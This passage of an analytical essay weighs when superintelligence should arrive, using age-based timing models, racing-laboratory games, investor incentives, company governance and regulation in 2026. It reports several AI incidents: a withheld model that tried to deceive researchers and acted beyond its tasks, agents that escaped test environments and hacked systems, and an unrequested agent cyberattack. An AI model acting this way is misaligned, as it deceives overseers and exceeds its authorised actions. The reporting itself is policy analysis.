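Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming anyway faces a different choice. According to 赵, Musk told The Economist that AI seemed unstoppable and that he couldn't halt it even if he wanted to. He thought the best option was to take part and influence the result. Amodei likewise calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build it first.

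If rivals will launch at about the same time whatever you do, your age hardly matters compared with whether your involvement makes the launch safer. Amodei thinks Anthropic's does, because a successful and careful company pushes others to copy its practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of those practices to tell the companies they turned down why.

He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and another year of safety work would lower it to 18. If a careful company brings the launch forward by a year, everyone loses that two-point reduction. Avoiding a year of ordinary deaths offsets only about 0.6 points of it. The company's care would have to lower the risk by roughly another 1.5 points before people now alive were better off. It may well do that,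 but every company can believe the same about itself, and if most of them are wrong, the launch will be both earlier and more dangerous.

Krueger thinks the leaders are scared of what they are building and would like someone to defuse the race, but wrongly believe that nobody can. He thinks governments could slow it greatly by controlling the huge stocks of computer chips that AI companies need. If he is right, the leaders could help to keep the prediction that "someone else will build it" from coming true.

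### Money and national power

The leaders are more reluctant to cite profit. *People must remain in control of the future*, the November essay by OpenAI's Altman and Brockman, discusses AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. Its commercial argument is that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent any one group from gaining too much power. Its national argument is that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, with defence against cyberattacks among the benefits.

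Competition may well bring these public benefits. But a company also earns money from getting ahead, and its shareholders would bear only part of the harm if the launch killed everyone. Amodei says that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and Quartz noted that in *The Adolescence of Technology* he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap. Krueger listed the desire to make "tons of money" among the industry's motives. He also said that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution. They might not consider even a launch that killed everyone a failure, though Krueger didn't say how many people hold this view.

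### A change of mind in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) discussed autonomous AI with goals of its own, biological and cyber weapons, and AI-enabled dictatorship. The essay, about 20,000 words long, came out on 26 January (Kahn, 2026). Haggstrom admired its openness about risk but complained that Amodei still insisted on pushing ahead. The final paragraph appalled him most, because he thought Amodei presented himself there as a kind of superhero leading humanity to a glorious future.

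Haggstrom also objected to how Amodei dismissed theoretical arguments that advanced AI would seek power. Amodei had written that a decade of working with messy AI systems made him sceptical of such reasoning. Haggstrom replied that if this experience gave Amodei grounds for optimism, he should explain them.

By September, Amodei had become more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

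He also explained that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument for reaching AGI quickly and pausing near the end, except that Amodei wants to slow down before AGI arrives.

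If Amodei is right about how much a short delay would help, even old people should want one. Suppose two more years would halve a 20 percent risk. The first year would then lower it by about 6 points, while an 80-year-old would lose about 4 points to the chance of dying during that year. A patient with six months to live would still lose by waiting.

Other leaders agreed with Amodei within hours. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said the need to "pace the frontier" had been a main topic at OpenAI in the preceding weeks (*Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*, Gupta, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" (*'Dario is right'*, Brewster, 2026). Hassabis thought the details needed work but called the direction correct (*After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind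 founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

In July, Hassabis called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). In October, he described that year's hacks by AI agents as "early warning shots" and said bigger ones could follow within a year or two if security didn't improve (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026).

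The leaders' beliefs about AI changed between January and September, while their ages and fortunes hardly did. This suggests that beliefs explain how fast they want to go better than exposure does. Their new position is also closer to the best timing for people their age in the timing models, so it is less puzzling than before that people who are already secure want to move fast.

It hasn't gone away, because "slowing down" can mean slowing very little. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress, and Altman and Brockman still call it "imperative" to build smarter AI. In November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). The best delay in the table for people of Amodei's age is about 13 years. The comparison is loose, because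 the 14-day wait applies to one step in development and Amodei says it may get longer.

### Researchers at large

The heads of a few companies don't speak for AI researchers in general, most of whom work elsewhere. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers given in summer 2024 by 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers. About 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations. The paper compares their answers with those that members of the British public gave the ONS in 2023.

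| Opinion | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

Researchers and the public largely agreed about the harms. Both ranked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime highest. They disagreed much more about whether AI would do any good. People who expect little benefit have little reason to accept even a small risk, so this gap alone could make the public more cautious than researchers.

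O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, 4 percent named alignment and control, and 11 percent named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. But a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction might still worry more about criminals using AI, because that is almost certain to happen. The researchers also answered before the advances and incidents that alarmed the laboratory heads in 2026.

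The comparison is also rough because fewer than 8 percent of the researchers invited completed the survey, and those who did lived in 92 countries, although those in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest. An earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found them more divided. About 41 percent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public, and 21 percent were simply positive, compared with 4 percent of the public.

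### Inside the laboratories

Staff at the leading companies may think differently from academics, but the evidence is thin. In Field's survey of 111 experts, most AI safety researchers said humanity should build AGI "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and about a third preferred rapid development. Industry respondents also agreed most strongly that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among academics and 1.6 among safety researchers.

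Fewer than 20 of the respondents worked in industry, though, and they didn't necessarily work at a leading laboratory. These industry respondents disagreed more strongly than either other group with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Field's results show more clearly that people who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about it. This could mean that learning about the subject makes people worry, or that worried people choose to study it.

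Some of the highest estimates come from people who have left the laboratories. In September 2026, a departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). In October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, put the ten-year risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). People who resign and speak out are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, so their estimates can't represent the whole staff. Like Amodei, Turner thought the risk could still change ("It depends on what we do next"), and he wanted companies to slow their largest training runs.

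## What developers and investors do, and how far the public can change it

Revealed preference is the economists' term for what people's actions can imply about what they want. Someone who risks a fatal accident at work for slightly higher pay seems to think the money is worth the danger. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps building AI while its head sees a 20 percent risk of catastrophe seems to think the benefits are worth that risk.

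A worker's decision to take a dangerous job can show how much risk they accept, because they could avoid the accident by turning the job down. A laboratory that stops building can't avoid the catastrophe if a rival launches at about the time it would have. Its head might privately want a delay of 13 years, one year or none, and in each case the best move could be to keep building, so that decision doesn't show which delay they prefer.

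### Two laboratories that would both rather wait

Suppose two equally advanced laboratories, A and B, could each launch superintelligence today, with a 20 percent risk that everyone dies. If both wait a year, safety work lowers the risk to 18 percent. The head of each laboratory puts the value of surviving a successful launch at 100, and the extra value of being first (in money, fame or influence over the result) at 10. If they launch together, each has an even chance of being first. These are the expected values for the head of A:

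| | B launches now | B waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| A launches now | 84 | 88 |
| A waits a year | 80 | 86.1 |

If both wait, for example, A's head has an 82 percent chance of a result worth 105 on average, so the expected value is 86.1. A middle-aged head's own risk of dying during the year would lower that by only about 0.2.

Both heads prefer a joint delay to a joint launch, by 86.1 to 84. But A does better by launching whether B waits or launches, and the same is true for B, so both launch now. Being first only has to be worth a little over 5 for this to happen. With four laboratories, about 3.4 is enough, because each has a smaller chance of winning if they all wait.

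Below that level, the result depends on whether A and B trust each other to wait. If being first is worth only 2, A's head should wait when the chance that B will wait too is at least 40 percent.

A race like this can lead to a launch that is too early for both the old and the young. Under Bostrom's staged schedule, a pause of about four months after AGI arrives cuts a 20 percent risk to 14 percent, and even an average 80-year-old should want that pause. If the two heads each value being first at 20, launching alone is worth 96 to each of them and a joint pause 94.7, so both launch at once. The heads, the 25-year-old and the 80-year-old all end up worse off than they would with a joint pause, and only people very close to death gain.

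Bostrom thinks when AGI arrives depends largely on how hard it is to build and how much companies invest, and competition currently drives that investment. He thinks the pause afterwards may be more of a deliberate choice by company leaders or policymakers. In this example, a company leader has that choice only if the company has a secure lead. A laboratory more than four months ahead could pause and still be first, and that outcome would be worth 103 to its leader instead of 96.

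### An investor with a deadline

An investor can prefer a fast launch even if the laboratory has no rival. A fund might hold a stake that would be worth $1 billion after a successful launch, and want a return of 15 percent a year. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, an immediate launch is worth $800 million to the fund. If a year of safety work cut the risk to 18 percent, waiting would be worth only $713 million today, because the fund discounts the later payoff by 15 percent. The fund would agree to wait only if that year cut the risk to 8 percent or less.

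For everyone now alive, a fall of about 0.6 points would justify the same delay. Even a patient shareholder who wanted only a 5 percent annual return would need a fall of 4 points.

The fund's loss is also capped at $100 million, so a launch that killed everyone would cost it the same as an ordinary bankruptcy. Suppose a safety measure would lower the catastrophe risk by 2 percentage points but take $50 million off the value of the stake. The fund would turn it down, since an 82 percent chance of $950 million is worth less than an 80 percent chance of $1 billion. This calculation leaves out the 164 million expected deaths that the measure would prevent.

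The fund's managers would die too, so their own interests may differ from the fund's. A partner who expects $10 million from an immediate launch loses about $1.1 million if it comes a year later. The 2 percentage points of added safety outweigh that loss only for someone who values their own life above roughly $55 million. Many rich people probably do, but a partner who delayed the launch for this reason would be putting their own safety ahead of their clients' returns.

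Many venture funds also have to return their clients' money after about ten years. If this fund closes in a year and the laboratory wants to delay the launch by two, the fund must sell its stake before the launch. The delay would be worth $634 million to an investor who could keep its stake, but only $507 million if the fund had to sell in a hurry at a 20 percent discount. Listing the company on a stock exchange reduces this pressure, because investors can sell to one another without forcing a launch.

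The fund in this example would want superintelligence to arrive just as soon even if it cured nobody. The fund's preferred date might suit an 80-year-old, but it doesn't depend on how many people die of old age before then.

### The record on speed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A company can divide the same progress into smaller steps, so frequent releases don't prove that research is speeding up.

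Better evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which invited the nonprofit METR to study its internal data and interview its staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The data covered about 11 weeks from mid-August, and Amodei published his call for a slower pace in the middle of that period.

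Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on a summary.

Anthropic has also committed to enormous spending. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that its October filing to go public lists $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he counts more than leases.

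Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $800 billion in commitments equals about twelve years of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, as it just had, the company would take in that much within two years. The commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to keep growing, whatever its founders think about the risks. It isn't short of money yet, though. Mowshowitz calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

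Figures on safety are scarcer. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, while research carried out by AI systems used about 12 percent (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). One week is a small sample, and some safety research needs more thought than computing power. But doubling the safety share to 12 percent would take only about a sixteenth of the computing power that other research uses. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect such figures to change if laboratories coordinated on a slower pace.

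In July 2023, OpenAI set itself a much higher target, promising to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

Anthropic has also weakened a promise of its own, its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, described the policy as a pledge to stop building systems that the company could no longer control. Anthropic loosened the pledge to compete with its peers, according to the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. Someone who thought the original pledge set the right level of risk could still have loosened it if keeping it would only have let a less careful company take the lead.

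### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed in late September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar reports that in internal tests the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so these faults mattered more than they would in a chatbot.

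The decision shows that safety tests can stop a release even when a company is publishing models nearly every month. Bostrom's models of safety testing depend on tests having this effect. But the decision is weak evidence of how much catastrophe risk OpenAI would accept. Customers don't want an agent that opens their apps without permission, so a company that cared only about profit might also have shelved the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited a month or two longer for a better flagship model.

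OpenAI made a second, costlier decision in September. An AI agent had broken out of the closed environment where the company was training it, and OpenAI responded by temporarily halting both training and tests of its strongest models. Altman and Brockman say this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause probably set the company back more than holding back a finished model would have, because it delayed the next model as well as customers' access.

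### A limit that companies could share

The laboratory heads want rules that would make their rivals slow down too. Amodei proposed three steps in September. The first is for companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. He committed Anthropic only to this step. The second is common limits among companies in democratic countries, and the third is, as far as possible, an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

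Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's filing this way, with the company accepting the evaluators on its own but insisting that the rest apply across the industry. The head of a laboratory in the two-laboratory example would do the same, because a laboratory does better if both wait than if both launch, but does worst if it waits alone.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing a shared limit on AI models on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing between eight equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually use its logarithm, called loss. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although he knew competitors would learn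 from them how far ahead or behind OpenAI was (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

A week later, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it crossed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

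Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that loss could serve as the limit by itself (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss measures what a model learns when it is first trained to predict text, but not what it learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and doing tasks well.

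Kaplan's examples, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), are older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a broad measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on ability, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

He also thinks companies could adjust their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. If a limit covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that pursues the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it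 speeds up AI research.

These objections seem right to me. A measure that companies can manipulate is less accurate, and it also makes violations easier to hide, so the penalty has to be larger to deter them. In the two-laboratory example, A's head gains 1.9 by launching while B waits, so a penalty worth 2 would be enough to keep A waiting if it were certain to be applied. If A could hide the violation three times out of four, the penalty would have to be nearly 8, most of what being first is worth. Computing power is easier to verify, and Anthropic has suggested using it as "a critical lever" in slowing development, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But a limit on computing power would miss improvements that let companies do more with the same chips.

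In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would probably stay in front. Amodei's call for a joint slowdown therefore doesn't show how much profit he would give up for safety, though he may still be sincere.

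### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's public shareholders will have very little power over how fast it develops AI. Its IPO filing creates five classes of stock and offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Ordinary shares carry one vote each. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

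Anthropic's founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special vote ends once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety.

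This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who would vote for more speed, like the fund in the investor example. But shareholders can still sell, and a company with $800 billion of commitments will care about its share price. The founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which they can do without losing control. The promise reduces their financial reason to hurry, but they still have other reasons, such as fame, influence and the wish to beat rivals.

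Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation owned about 26 percent of the company at the time, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

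Formal power of this kind can fail when someone uses it. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to replace him but couldn't keep the company running without the people who wanted him back. Anthropic's trust has never faced such a test in public.

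Neither company gives the public a vote. At Anthropic, seven people could decide to wait much longer than its shareholders want, or launch much sooner than most of the public would accept.

### What the conduct fits

Under the timing models, an average 80-year-old would want superintelligence soon and would want treatments to reach patients quickly afterwards. The companies' speed fits the first wish. But the clearest evidence of their spending shows money going to computing power and AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz describes this self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company might choose this plan whether it wanted to help dying patients or only to sell software.

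In the standard example, a healthy 25-year-old would ideally wait about 20 years, but they get very little of that delay. OpenAI lost a month or two by shelving a model, and Anthropic's new rule delays one step in development by 14 days. Both delays are shorter even than the four-month pause that an 80-year-old should want once AGI arrives.

Shareholders' interests fit much more of the record, including frequent releases, rapid revenue growth and enormous leases. They may also explain why OpenAI withheld a model that its customers couldn't trust. They explain less well OpenAI's pause in training and its decision to publish figures that help competitors, though a reputation for safety has some commercial value.

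I think a race best explains how the companies behave. Anthropic speeds up while its head asks everyone to slow down, and it weakened a safety pledge because its rivals had made no similar promise. OpenAI says it wants common rules so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. In a race, a company whose head would like to wait 13 years acts much like one whose head would like to wait 13 months, so we can't tell from their record how much risk either company would accept if it alone could choose the date.

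Support for a binding limit with good inspections would be a better test, since a company that preferred a joint delay should want one. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Companies rarely ask for limits on their own core business plan, but doing so is consistent with being in a race they would rather slow together. Supporting a general proposal commits a company to little, however, and a harder test will come when legislators write a limit that would delay a particular company's next model.

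### Votes on data centres

OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to arrange this. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman still said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The direct votes Americans had cast on AI that month were about data centers.

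CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in almost all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

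These results show that voters can stop a project that needs their land, electricity and water. The measures weren't about extinction risk, so we can't infer from the results how much of it voters would accept. Someone could vote against a data centre to keep their bills down and still want superintelligence as soon as possible.

A developer can often move to another town, so 41 local decisions may change where companies build more than how much they build. If enough places refused, AI development would slow down, but the delay would come before AGI, when each month reduces risk less than it would just after AGI arrives. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a month's delay before AGI removes less than 0.2 percentage points of risk. Under Bostrom's staged schedule, a month's pause just after AGI arrives removes almost 2 points. By then the data centres are already running,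 and residents can't use a planning vote to impose a pause.

### Bills, campaign money and fines

National governments could impose a pause. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

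A pause of a few years fits the interests of the 25-year-old and, in the standard example, the 50-year-old. Under the timing models, a permanent ban would go much further than either should want, and it would be worst for an 80-year-old. The narrower ban is closer to what Amodei has asked for and to the safety standards that most voters in polls prefer to a ban. Either ban would leave foreign laboratories free to continue. In the two-laboratory example, a law that bound only A would leave A's head with 80 and wouldn't delay the launch, unless the government could also slow B. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, David Krueger regards the chip supply as the place to do that.

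The sponsors have little support from the White House. Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though it has also backed independent evaluators inside companies. In an ordinary election, voters can't choose a position on superintelligence separately from one on taxes or immigration, so a view held by a large majority in a poll may decide very few seats. The data-centre measures were unusual because each put a single question to a binding vote.

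Companies and their investors can concentrate on AI policy alone. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's venture firm and Greg Brockman. Brockman has since co-written OpenAI's proposal for shared limits. These positions are compatible if he wants a single national rule, but blocking state laws before a national one exists leaves companies with fewer limits in the meantime.

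Anthropic funded the other side of the argument about regulation, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company says that laws requiring transparency are no longer enough and that governments must do more. The donation is better evidence that Anthropic wants rules for everyone than an essay would be. It also means that much of the money on both sides comes from people who are building AI or investing in it.

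The European Union already has some of the powers that American campaigners want. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026)).

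For Anthropic, a fine of 3 percent of a year's revenue at its recent rate would be about $2 billion, which is large enough to make the company take an ordinary rule seriously but probably too small to stop a race. In the two-laboratory example, the head of a laboratory who breaks ranks gains about a fifth of what being first is worth. If being first were worth $1 trillion, the gain would be around $190 billion, nearly a hundred times the fine. Losing access to European customers could cost much more than the fine, but a company that expected superintelligence to transform the whole economy might accept even that.

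The European Commission may soon test how far its powers reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but couldn't stop a company from training and testing it.
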